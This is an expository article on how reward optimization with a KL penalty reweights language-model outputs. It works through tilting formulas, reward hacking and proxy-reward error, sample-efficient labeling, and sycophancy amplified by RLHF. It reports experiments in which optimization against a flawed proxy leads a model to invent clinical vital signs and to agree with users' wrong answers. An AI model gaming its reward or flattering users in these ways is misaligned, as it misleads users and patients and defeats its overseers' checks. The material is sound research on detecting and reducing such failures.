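# How reward optimization changes the probability of rare language model outputs

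## How reward optimization reweights a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Developers usually train it first to predict large amounts of text, and later to produce responses that earn a high reward, a number that represents how good a response is. The reward training shifts probability from some responses to others. A response with a probability of one half can at most double in probability, but a one-in-a-million response, which nobody may have seen before this training, can in principle become a million times more likely.

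For the most common version of this training, an exact formula gives the ideal outcome. It multiplies the original probability of each response by an exponential function of its reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Statisticians call this exponential tilting, and they worked out much of its behavior decades before language models existed. The formula lets us calculate how much more common a given kind of rare response becomes, and how large a scoring mistake must be for a bad response to dominate the model's outputs.

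### Responses, rewards and the KL penalty

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step probabilities. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition in training a model on human judgments of its text. For questions about reward, it is simpler to treat the model as one distribution over complete responses. The base model, π0, is that distribution before reward optimization, so π0(y) is the probability of response y to a fixed prompt.

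The reward r(y) can come from a program that runs tests, from another language model acting as a judge, or from a reward model fitted to human choices. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four continuations of a text, asked them to pick the best, and trained a network to score the winner above the rest. Another common approach is to have people compare two responses at a time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe as widely used, the probability that a person prefers y to y′ is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))), which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Training a language model on a reward fitted to human choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

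If training only maximized the average reward, the best possible model would always produce the highest-scoring response, or choose only among the top few if they tied. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and points out that even a perfect reward would cause it. An imperfect reward adds a second problem, because a reward model fitted to samples from the base model may give meaningless scores to text very different from those samples. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the base model. In their experiments on writing style, the human labelers judged only the style, and the penalty was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

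The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the new model π from the base model:

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π0(y) )

The sum is over all responses, and the logarithm is natural, so the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Each response's term is weighted by its probability under the new model, so changing the probability of a response that stays rare adds little to the divergence. For example, raising one response from one in a million to one in a thousand, while scaling all the others down equally, gives a divergence of about 0.006 nats. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't rule out a thousandfold increase in the probability of a rare response.

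Training then aims to maximize

J(π) = (average of r under π) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π0)

Here β is the tilt strength, as in Shapira and colleagues. A larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization, and the penalty coefficient is 1/β. Ziegler and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) write β for the penalty coefficient itself, so comparing their formulas with those here requires replacing their β with 1/β. According to the textbook, programs usually apply the reward once, at the end of the response, and the penalty at each token, as the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. These differences add up to the log ratio for the whole response.

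### The tilted model

The maximum of J has a short derivation, which Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give in an appendix. Start by writing the objective as a single sum:

J(π) = (1/β) Σ π(y) log( π0(y) exp(β r(y)) / π(y) )

The product π0(y) exp(β r(y)) is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Its sum is the normalizer Z, which is also the average of exp(β r) under the base model. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, the tilted model:

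q(y) = π0(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z

Now replace the product in the objective with Z q(y). The factor Z comes out of the logarithm as a constant, and what remains is a KL divergence:

J(π) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π ‖ q)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals q. So the tilted model q has the highest score, (1/β) log Z, and any other model π scores (1/β) KL(π ‖ q) lower.

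For any two responses, the formula gives

q(y) / q(y′) = π0(y) / π0(y′) × exp(β (r(y) − r(y′)))

Two responses with the same reward keep their old relative frequency, whatever happens to everything else. With β = 2, a reward advantage of 3 multiplies the relative frequency by e⁶, or about 400. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little until one knows the scale of the rewards. (Ziegler and colleagues fixed that scale by normalizing their reward to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base model.)

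Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(β r) as the evidence, and the tilted model as the posterior. Some developers set a KL budget instead of a penalty. They maximize average reward among models whose KL divergence from the base model stays below a limit. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that the solution is again a tilted model, with β set so that the divergence equals the budget.

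### How much a set of outputs grows

Most questions about rare outputs concern a whole set of them, such as all responses that contain an invented fact. Call the set E. Its probability under the tilted model is the sum of q(y) over its members. Write M(E) for the average of exp(β r) over the responses in E, weighted by their base-model probabilities. Then

q(E) = π0(E) × M(E) / Z

The amplification factor of E, its new probability divided by its old one, is therefore M(E) / Z. Z is the same average taken over all responses, so E becomes more likely when M(E) is above Z and less likely when it is below. Shapira and colleagues prove the equivalent statement that E becomes more likely exactly when M(E) exceeds the average of exp(β r) over all responses outside E.

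Rarity plays no part in that condition. A rare set with poor rewards becomes rarer still. How rare a set is does limit how far it can grow, because a probability cannot exceed one and so the factor cannot exceed 1/π0(E). The odds, meaning the probability of E divided by the probability of everything else, have no such ceiling, and they give a cleaner rule:

new odds of E = old odds of E × M(E) / M(outside E)

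The multiplier on the right does not contain π0(E). As long as E stays rare after the tilt, its odds nearly equal its probability, so the amplification factor is close to this multiplier.

In a small example, a prompt has three possible responses. The base model gives a vague answer 90% of the time, a helpful answer 9.9% of the time, and confident nonsense 0.1% of the time. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 3 respectively. At β = 1 the products π0 exp(β r) are 0.9, 0.269 and 0.020, so their sum Z is 1.19, and dividing each product by Z gives the new probabilities. At β = 4 the product for the nonsense is about 163, and Z is 169. The table shows the results, with amplification factors in brackets.

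| Response | Reward | Base model | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague answer | 0 | 90% | 75.7% (0.84) | 0.5% (0.006) |
| Helpful answer | 1 | 9.9% | 22.6% (2.3) | 3.2% (0.32) |
| Confident nonsense | 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% (17) | 96.3% (963) |

At β = 1 the tilt appears to work. The helpful answer is more than twice as likely as it was under the base model, the nonsense is still under 2%, and the KL divergence from the base model is only 0.10 nats. At β = 4 the divergence is 6.55 nats and the nonsense has most of the probability. The helpful answer is now less likely than it was under the base model, even though its reward is well above the base model's average of 0.1, because its exponential reward of e⁴, or about 55, is less than the Z of 169.

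If the nonsense starts ten times rarer, at 0.01%, and the vague answer gets the freed probability, the amplification factor for the nonsense at β = 1 is still 17. At β = 4 its odds grow about 25,800-fold, within 0.1% of the earlier figure. The tenfold lower starting probability only reduces its final probability from 96% to 72%.

### Proxy reward, true reward and best-of-n

The score that training optimizes is the proxy reward. The quality that the score is supposed to measure is the true reward, and the reward error of a response is the first minus the second. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, set up the problem in this way, with the proxy as the sum of true utility and an error term. In the tilt the two parts multiply:

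exp(β × proxy reward) = exp(β × true reward) × exp(β × reward error)

An error of 3 at β = 4 therefore inflates a response's weight by a factor of e¹², or about 160,000. Suppose the nonsense in the example has a true reward of 0, like the vague answer, and the other two scores are correct. The average true reward then equals the probability of the helpful answer. It rises from 0.099 at β = 0 to 0.226 at β = 1, then falls to 0.032 at β = 4, while the average proxy reward rises from 0.10 to 0.28 to 2.92.

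Reward hacking means getting high proxy reward without the behavior that the reward was meant to measure. Kwa and colleagues cite the example of an agent in a racing video game that was trained on a badly specified score. It scored a lot of points but failed to complete the course.

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward without any training. It draws n responses from the base model, scores them, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. With n = 1 this is the base model, and a larger n means stronger optimization. Best-of-n also reweights the base model, but by a power of each response's reward rank rather than the tilt's exponential of the reward.

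### Light and heavy tails

The word "tail" has two meanings here. A tail of outputs is a set of responses with very small probability under the base model. The upper tail of the reward distribution describes how often a response drawn from the base model has a reward above some large value x. These are different because many rare responses have ordinary rewards, even though very high rewards are rare.

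The upper tail of a distribution can be light or heavy. In the definition that Kwa and colleagues use, a distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

exp(t x) × P(value > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding x decays more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In a light-tailed distribution, it decays at least exponentially fast. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while the lognormal and the Pareto, a power law that economists often fit to the highest incomes, are heavy-tailed. The same definitions apply to the reward error.

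Whether the tilted model exists depends on how heavy the reward's tail is. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, the average of exp(β r) is infinite for every positive β, so there is no finite Z to divide by. With a light tail, Z is finite at least for small β. Strictly speaking, this problem never arises for a real language model, because responses of limited length form a finite set. Their rewards therefore have a maximum, and Z is always finite. Kwa and colleagues address this in a footnote by counting rewards as effectively heavy-tailed if they reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over the range they cover.

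### Where exponential tilting came from

Exponential tilting began in insurance mathematics. The Swedish actuary Fredrik Esscher used such a transformation in a 1932 paper on the theory of risk, which Cramér (1938) credits in a footnote to *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*. Cramér wanted the probability that a sum of many independent claims would be far larger than expected. The central limit theorem says that such sums are approximately normal, but this approximation is only reliable near the average. So Cramér multiplied the distribution of a single claim by exp(h y), where y is the size of the claim, and divided by the average of that exponential. With the right h, the improbable total becomes typical under the new distribution, where the normal approximation works well. An exact formula then converts the result back to the original distribution. The method works only if the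 average of exp(h y) is finite for h near zero, which rules out heavy tails.

Siegmund (1976), in *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests*, later used the tilt in simulation. He drew random samples from a tilted distribution, under which the rare event happens often, and weighted each sample to undo the tilt. A later paper, *Rare event simulation for Markov modulated walks*, credits him with the first logarithmically efficient method for random walks with independent, light-tailed steps. Roughly, this means that as the event's probability p shrinks, the number of samples needed grows more slowly than any positive power of 1/p. Reward optimization applies the tilt to the model that people go on to use, whereas Cramér and Siegmund used it only to study an event that stayed rare.

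*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) traces the KL penalty used in language models to KL control, a branch of control theory from the 2000s. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained models with the exact optimum, for a small model whose reward function they knew. In 2022, Korbak and colleagues wrote out the tilt for language models in general, as a posterior distribution that is the target of training.

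Real training only approximates the tilted model. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, adjust a limited set of weights using noisy samples, and Korbak and colleagues note that those weights may be unable to represent the tilted model. Dandapanthula and colleagues list the exact tilt as one of the idealizations in their theory.

The trained model could differ greatly from the tilted model on rare outputs even when it scores close to the maximum of the objective. Its shortfall in the objective is (1/β) KL(π ‖ q), and rare outputs contribute little to this quantity. Suppose the tilted model gives a set of responses a probability of one in ten thousand and the trained model gives it ten times that, with the same relative probabilities within the set and outside it. The KL divergence between them is then only about 0.0014 nats.

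## Rare outputs that the reward overrates: a two-group model and a clinical-notes experiment

In the three-response example, confident nonsense became the dominant response because the reward scored it highest. Dandapanthula and colleagues reduce this kind of failure to an exactly solvable model with two groups of outputs. One good output stands for all the acceptable responses to a prompt, and there are K bad outputs. The base model produces the good output with probability 1 − ε and each bad one with probability ε/K, so ε is the total probability of a bad output. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for every bad one. The proxy reward is also 0 for the good output, but it is a positive number γ for every bad one, so γ is the margin by which the proxy ranks a bad output above the good one. The reward error of a bad output is therefore 1 + γ.

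### How much optimization it takes

The tilt multiplies the weight of every bad output by exp(β γ) and leaves the weight of the good output unchanged. K drops out, and

odds of a bad output = ε / (1 − ε) × exp(β γ)

Bad outputs reach a probability of one half when these odds equal 1, which happens at

β = log((1 − ε) / ε) / γ

The table gives this threshold for ε = 0.001, along with the tilt strengths at which bad outputs reach 1% and 99%.

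| Margin γ | β for 1% bad | β for 50% bad | β for 99% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.1 | 69.1 | 115 |
| 0.5 | 4.62 | 13.8 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 2.31 | 6.91 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 3.45 | 5.75 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 1.38 | 2.30 |

Every increase of 2.3/γ in the tilt strength β multiplies the odds of a bad output by ten. With γ = 1, one output in a hundred is bad at β = 2.31, and bad outputs become as common as good ones at about three times that β. Rarity offers little protection because this threshold depends only on the logarithm of how rare bad outputs are initially. If they were a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, the threshold would only double. Doubling the margin γ would then return it to its original value.

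The threshold depends on γ, not on the full reward error. If the proxy gave the bad outputs −0.1, the reward error would be 0.9, nearly the whole difference in quality between good and bad outputs, but the tilt would still make the bad outputs rarer. At +0.1, the error is only slightly larger, at 1.1, but the bad outputs eventually become the majority.

The model is pessimistic in assuming that its proxy contains no useful information. The proxy scores only the wrong group higher, so even a little optimization does harm. In the three-response example, the proxy also scored helpful answers above vague ones, and true quality rose before it fell.

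### Why a check on typical outputs misses the error

Developers usually check a proxy by comparing it with human judgments on a sample of the model's outputs. In the two-group model, the average reward error under the base model is ε(1 + γ) and the average squared error is ε(1 + γ)². For ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, these are 0.002 and 0.004, which would look excellent in a validation report. At the threshold, β = 6.91, half of the outputs are bad, so the average error is 1, which is 500 times the average under the base model.

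The check also has about a 90% chance of finding no bad outputs in a hundred samples from the base model. The developer needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, reach a similar conclusion without splitting the outputs into two groups. They assume that true rewards under the base model are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy shuffles these scores among the responses without changing their overall distribution. The KL divergence of the tilted model then depends only on β, but the shuffling does change the average true reward, in which a response with proxy score u has a weight proportional to exp(β u). At β = 20 the KL divergence is 2.0 nats, and 86% of the tilted model's outputs come from the top tenth of proxy scores, so errors in the lower nine tenths have little effect on that average.

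They computed the win rate, how often the tilted model's response beats one from the base model, for a proxy that reverses the order of the best responses and ranks the rest correctly. It looked acceptable at small KL divergence and then collapsed as the divergence grew. A proxy that ranked only the top 10% correctly came close to the best possible win rate at moderate KL divergence. A proxy's average accuracy over typical outputs therefore poorly predicts how it will behave under strong optimization, because the average gives the top tenth of scores only a tenth of the weight.

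### What a KL budget permits

A KL budget also limits how common a rare set of outputs can become, and the limit is easy to work out. Let a set of outputs have probability p under the base model and q after optimization. The cheapest way to get from p to q is to scale all the outputs in the set by one factor and all the outputs outside it by another. The KL divergence is then that of a choice between two outcomes:

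d(q, p) = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Any other way of reaching q requires a larger KL divergence. Therefore, any q for which d(q, p) is at most D can be reached with a KL budget of D. The table lists the largest such q.

| KL budget (nats) | Largest q, p = one in a thousand | Largest q, p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.82% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% |
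| 5 | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% |

One nat of KL divergence is enough to make a one-in-a-million output 95,000 times more common. Moving all the probability onto a set of outputs that originally had probability p takes log(1/p) nats, which is 13.8 for one in a million and 6.9 for one in a thousand.

A KL budget small enough to keep rare outputs rare by itself would leave little room for any other change to the model. Guaranteeing that a set of outputs with a one-in-a-million probability stays below 1% requires a budget under 0.082 nats, and guaranteeing that its probability grows no more than tenfold requires about 0.000014 nats. If rewards are roughly normally distributed, a budget of D nats lets the average reward rise by about √(2D) standard deviations, so the stricter budget would allow a gain of about 0.005 standard deviations.

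These are upper limits, and optimization comes close to them only if the proxy gives the set high scores. In the two-group model, the tilt reaches the limit exactly because only the bad outputs score above the good output, so the whole budget goes to them. With a real proxy, other high-scoring outputs use part of the same budget.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gives a practical example of the trade-off. The task was to satisfy prompt constraints that a program can check. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the program's results lowered response quality. Raising the KL penalty coefficient to 0.05 (β = 20) restored quality to the base model's level, but constraint satisfaction then rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. A method that changed the reward reached 28.78 at about the same quality.

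A further difficulty arises if the base model imitates people whom the developer trusts. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that a good imitator must give some probability to things those people would never do, since its data cannot rule them out. A new model can raise that probability while its KL divergence from the imitator stays small, even though its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

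Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that favors hypotheses with short descriptions. Suppose an event occurs for the first time and a short program can describe it. The imitator's prediction must then give a weight of at least about 2^(−Δ) to the hypothesis that the people it imitates will now start to maximize the reward. Here Δ is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the reward, the event and the level of reward to reach. Switching to the reward-maximizing behavior therefore adds at most about Δ bits of KL divergence, for the same reason that moving onto a set of probability p adds log(1/p). At 20 bits, the weight is at least about one in a million, and the added KL divergence is at most about 13.9 nats over the agent's entire lifetime. More training data hardly raises this limit.

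Nobody can run this ideal imitator, and Cohen and colleagues say systems at the time were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. They looked for related behavior by fine-tuning a language model, and called the result bad but not catastrophic.

### How many labels it takes to find the bad outputs

If limiting the optimization has large drawbacks, a developer can try to correct the proxy first. Dandapanthula and colleagues study the case where experts can label only a small number n of outputs with their true reward. The developer is free to choose which outputs to label, uses the labels to correct the proxy, and then optimizes the base model against the corrected proxy.

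The two-group model assumes the simplest kind of correction, in which the proxy takes the true value on every labeled output and keeps its old value everywhere else. A labeled bad output then has a weight of (ε/K) exp(−β) in the tilt, while an unlabeled one keeps its weight of (ε/K) exp(β γ). With ε = 0.001, K = 100, γ = 1 and β = 10, the tilted model produces a bad output 96% of the time if there are no labels. This probability is still 69% after the experts have labeled 90 of the 100 bad outputs and 18% after 99, and it falls to nearly zero only when all 100 are labeled.

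So the experts have to see essentially all of the bad outputs. This is the coupon collector's problem of finding how many random draws it takes to get every item in a set. With K equally likely items, it takes about K log K draws, because the last few missing items take many draws to turn up. If the labeled outputs come from the base model, only a fraction ε of them are bad, so the experts need about (K/ε) log K labels. In the example, that is about 460,000 labels, compared with about 460 if every output were bad.

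The theorem turns this into bounds that hold with high probability. Applied to the example with a 5% chance of failure, it gives the following:

- With 71,000 labels on base-model samples, at least 12 of the 100 bad outputs remain unlabeled, and the tilted model produces bad outputs more than 70% of the time.
- With about 1,540 labels on samples from a better distribution, the envelope described below, the experts find all of them.
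- No distribution of independent draws can do the job with 71 labels or fewer.

The lower bound applies to independent random draws. A developer who already had a list of the bad outputs would need only K labels. The correction rule is also deliberately weak, because a label doesn't change the proxy's score for similar outputs. An expert who sees one invented blood pressure reading can write a rule against all such readings, and K then becomes the number of kinds of mistake, which could be small. But the factor of 1/ε remains, since someone still has to come across the first example.

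### Envelope sampling

The obvious remedy is to sample from a model optimized against the uncorrected proxy, because that optimization makes the overrated outputs common. Envelope sampling starts from this idea and adds a correction for outputs that are still rare in the optimized model.

The correction comes from a bound on regret, which here means how much lower the final model scores on the true KL-penalized objective than the best possible model:

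regret ≤ (β / 2) × C × V

V is the variance of the proxy's remaining error, measured on the distribution that supplies the outputs for labeling. C, the coverage factor, is the largest ratio between an output's probability in any model that optimization might lead to and its probability in the labeling distribution. If the labeling distribution is the base model and ε = 0.001, an output that the tilt raises to the 50% threshold has a ratio of 500, so the regret can be large even when the measured error is small.

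The result of optimization depends on the true reward, which nobody knows in advance. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the true reward and the corrected proxy both lie within a certain distance of the original proxy. For each output, they take the highest probability it could receive under any reward within this distance. These maximum probabilities form the envelope, and dividing them by their sum gives a distribution to sample from. A theorem that Yuri Shtarkov proved in 1987 for data compression implies that this distribution has the smallest worst-case C.

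The envelope has a simple formula. Let s be the probability of an output under the model optimized against the original proxy. Raising the reward of that output alone by σ multiplies its odds by exp(β σ), so its highest possible probability is

s / (s + (1 − s) exp(−β σ))

The size of σ depends on the assumed distance. M limits the standard deviation of the change in reward under the optimized model, and S limits its range. Changing a single output's reward by σ produces a standard deviation of σ √(s(1 − s)), so σ is the smaller of M / √(s(1 − s)) and S. Rare outputs gain the most proportionally. If β σ = 5, an output at 50% rises to 99% and one at 0.1% rises to 13%, so the first goes from 500 times as likely as the second to about 8 times as likely.

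In practice the method has four steps:

1. Optimize the base model against the original proxy.
2. Draw outputs from the optimized model and keep each with a probability proportional to its envelope value divided by s. Common outputs are more likely to be dropped.
3. Have experts label the outputs that remain, and correct the proxy.
4. Go back to the base model and optimize it against the corrected proxy.

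The second step can require very many draws. In a small simulation at β = 2, with only five possible outputs, it took an expected 240,000 draws to keep one output. Alternatively, researchers can add a bonus for rare outputs to the reward and train a model to sample from the envelope directly. This worked in small problems where the researchers could list every output, but they have not yet shown that it scales to language models.

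The assumption that the true reward is close to the proxy is harder to deal with, because a developer usually can't verify it without the labels that the method is supposed to reduce the need for.

### Clinical notes

The main experiment used transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. The base model, Qwen3-4B, wrote a clinical note for each visit. The proxy was a larger model, Qwen3-8B, instructed to score how completely the note covered nine elements such as the patient's history, vital signs and treatment plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the true reward, a quality score from 0 to 1, and counted invented findings.

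The proxy gave credit for documented vital signs, whether or not anyone had measured them. In one visit the doctor said only that the vital signs looked completely normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three other invented measurements. The proxy gave the note 18 out of 18 points, and the reference model rated its quality 0.5.

To correct the proxy, another model read eight labeled notes and rewrote the proxy's scoring instructions. The notes came from the base model in one arm of the experiment and from the envelope in the other. The researchers then trained the base model against each corrected proxy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They repeated everything with three random seeds. The table shows the share of notes with three or more invented vital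 signs, and the average quality.

| DPO updates | Invented vitals, base-model labels | Invented vitals, envelope labels | Quality, base-model labels | Quality, envelope labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| 64 | 15.1% | 2.1% | 0.589 | 0.666 |
| 128 | 19.8% | 1.0% | 0.563 | 0.658 |

After 32 updates, the two arms were indistinguishable, and a check at that point would have found nothing wrong. By 128 updates, base-model labels had led to a twelvefold increase in notes with several invented vital signs. The proxy's original completeness score rose throughout in both arms.

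The size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is clear. The 1.6% is a single note out of 64, and the 95% interval for the 19.8% runs from 4.7% to 42.2%. An earlier run had 1,600 notes per condition but used older models and only one seed. In that run, the share rose from 0.8% to 22.1% with the uncorrected proxy and to 17.4% after correction with base-model notes. It fell to 0.2% after correction with envelope notes.

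The base-model notes did reveal some of the problem. In one seed, the instructions rewritten from them warned against inventing unstated vital signs. They generally called for a lower score for such errors, whereas all the instructions rewritten from envelope notes required the minimum score for any invented numeric vital sign. So the two-group model, in which an output is either labeled or untouched, only loosely describes what happened. Each arm also had only three rewrites, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of notes and how much from how the rewriting model happened to phrase its rules.

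A further comparison suggests that most of the benefit came from labeling the outputs of an optimized model, and that the envelope's extra weighting did little in this experiment. The researchers labeled notes from the model optimized against the original proxy, without the step that drops common outputs. After 64 updates, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for base-model labels. The similar results for the first two methods are unsurprising because the researchers had set the envelope to keep about 80% of the draws, and 17 of the 24 labeled notes were the same in both cases.

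The evidence for the extra weighting comes mainly from simulations with four bad outputs that the proxy overrated to different degrees, scoring them 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At β = 2, the 3-point gap between the top two scores means that optimization multiplies the top output's probability by about 400 times as much as the next one's. Samples from the optimized model therefore exposed only the worst error, and most of the regret remained after 64 labels. The envelope exposed all four. Repeated rounds of optimizing and labeling might also find them one at a time, but each round would need new labels and another training run.

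The experiment used a language model in place of physicians, so the quality scores do not establish that the notes are clinically accurate. The theory also assumes that training produces the exact tilted model, but a short DPO run on a fixed set of notes from the base model does not.

### Questions with a mistaken user

The other experiment avoids the training problem by computing the tilt exactly. A Qwen3.8-27B model answered 58 trivia questions after a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The researchers allowed only two outputs per question, the correct answer and the user's, so they could read the base probabilities directly from the model. The proxy was the same model, instructed to reward agreement with the user. This bias was deliberate, but public reward models also show measurable biases toward agreement.

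The base model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and the tilted model did so 37.7% of the time at β = 4. Under the two-group formula, the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of a wrong answer grew, divided by β, should be the same constant γ at every tilt strength. We can check this using the results at other values of β.

| β | Wrong answers | Growth in odds | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|
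| 0 | 3.1% | 1 | – |
| 1 | 6.4% | 2.1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 12.6% | 4.5 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 37.7% | 19 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 89.5% | 269 | 0.70 |

The implied margin is nearly constant, even though the questions differ in base probability and proxy score. With γ = 0.74, the formula gives a 50% threshold of β = 4.7. This agreement supports the simplification to two groups, but it doesn't show whether real training follows the tilt, because the researchers calculated the tilt instead of training a model.

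They then corrected the proxy on labeled answers, and corrections for one question did not transfer to another. The next table compares three sources of answers to label at β = 4. The last column shows the number of draws needed to collect all 116 answers, two per question.

| Source of labeled answers | Wrong answers after 256 draws | Draws to collect all 116 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.5% | at least 14,200 |
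| Model optimized against the proxy | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 |

The number of draws differs by a factor of more than 31 between the first and last rows, close to the theorem's prediction of 1/ε, or about 32. About half of the draws from the envelope gave the wrong answer, compared with about 3% of draws from the base model.

The number of draws overstates the expert time needed, because nobody has to label the same answer twice. All three sources need 116 distinct labels to finish, but after 58, the error is 36.9% for base-model samples and 19.4% for the envelope. For long texts such as clinical notes, almost every draw is new, so the number of draws is the better measure of expert time.

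### When the reward prefers one good answer to another

The same exponential can also remove outputs worth keeping. If two acceptable answers are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001 (β = 1,000) makes the higher-scored answer e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe this coefficient as commonly used and conclude that loss of diversity is often the correct solution of the training objective, not a failure to optimize it. In one experiment they rewarded a model equally for answering "1" or "2", and all but one of the ordinary training runs converged on a single answer, usually the "1" that the base model already favored. The exact tilt would have kept the original ratio between the two, so the training process itself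 must have contributed to the loss of diversity. Their remedy raises the reward of rare answers that score above a chosen threshold, so that the tilted model gives every such answer the same probability. This restores diversity if the proxy is right about which answers are good, but it would also boost a rare bad answer that the proxy scores above the threshold.

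## Sycophancy: why the direction of change can depend on optimization strength

In the two-group model, every bad output has the same score, so the tilt makes bad outputs either more common at every β or rarer at every β. When scores vary within the groups, the same reward can reduce a behavior under weak optimization and increase it under strong optimization. Shapira and colleagues show how this happens with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse what the user seems to believe even when it is wrong. In one of their examples, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. A sycophantic response agrees, while a corrective one explains that muscle can't turn into fat.

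### The covariance identity

Let g(y) be any bounded number that describes a response. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The tilted model weights each response by exp(β r) / Z, so

average of g under the tilted model = (base-model average of g × exp(β r)) / Z

To get the change, subtract the base-model average of g. Since Z is itself the base-model average of exp(β r), we can write the subtracted term as (average of g) × (average of exp(β r)) / Z. The numerator is now the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of a covariance:

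change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(β r)) / Z

The covariance is under the base model, so the samples that determine the direction of change all come from the model before optimization.

For a yes/no behavior, let E be the set of responses that show it and p its probability under the base model. With M(E) again the average of exp(β r) within the set, the identity becomes

change in the probability of E = p (1 − p) × (M(E) − M(outside E)) / Z

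Amplification can be large even when p (1 − p) is near zero, because the last factor can be as large as 1/p. For the confident nonsense in the three-response example at β = 4, p (1 − p) is about 0.001 and the last factor is about 963, so the probability rises by 96 percentage points. Shapira and colleagues conclude that there is effectively no amplification when the base model almost always behaves the same way, because p (1 − p) is then near zero, but this holds only while the last factor is moderate.

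Under weak optimization, exp(β r) is close to 1 + β r and Z is close to 1. The change is then approximately β Cov(g, r), or for a yes/no behavior

change ≈ β p (1 − p) × (average reward in E − average reward outside E)

So weak optimization compares ordinary average rewards, while the exact formula compares average exponential rewards. The two comparisons can point in opposite directions.

### A reward that first suppresses harmful outputs and then amplifies them

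Suppose that harmless outputs always score 1. Harmful outputs score 0, except for 1% of them, which score 3. The average reward is 1 for harmless outputs and only 0.03 for harmful ones, so anyone comparing averages would expect optimization to suppress the harmful outputs. The exponential averages are

M(harmful) = 0.99 + 0.01 exp(3β) and M(harmless) = exp(β)

The two are equal when 0.99 + 0.01x³ = x, where x = exp(β). This equation factors into (x − 1)(x² + x − 99) = 0. Its only positive solution other than x = 1 is x = 9.46, or β = 2.25. When β is above 2.25, harmful outputs are more common than they were under the base model. The table assumes harmful outputs start at 10%.

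| β | Harmful outputs | Share of harmful outputs that score 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 6.5% | 4% |
| 1 | 4.6% | 17% |
| 1.3 | 4.3% | 33% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 80% |
| 2.25 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 31% | 99% |
| 4 | 77% | 99.9% |

A developer who tested this reward at β = 1 would see harmful outputs fall by more than half, although the same reward triples them at β = 3.

Harmful outputs start becoming more common at a β well below the one at which they return to their original level. Shapira and colleagues prove that the rate at which the average of g changes with β equals the covariance of g and r under the tilted model at that β, so each small increase in β acts like weak optimization starting from the current tilted model. By β = 1.3, a third of the remaining harmful outputs score 3, so the harmful group's average reward has reached 1, the same as the harmless group's. Increasing β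 further makes harmful outputs more common.

This example reverses the roles of the two groups in an example from the paper. In the paper's version, the undesirable responses all score 1 and the rare high scores belong to the other group, so weak optimization amplifies the undesirable behavior and strong optimization suppresses it.

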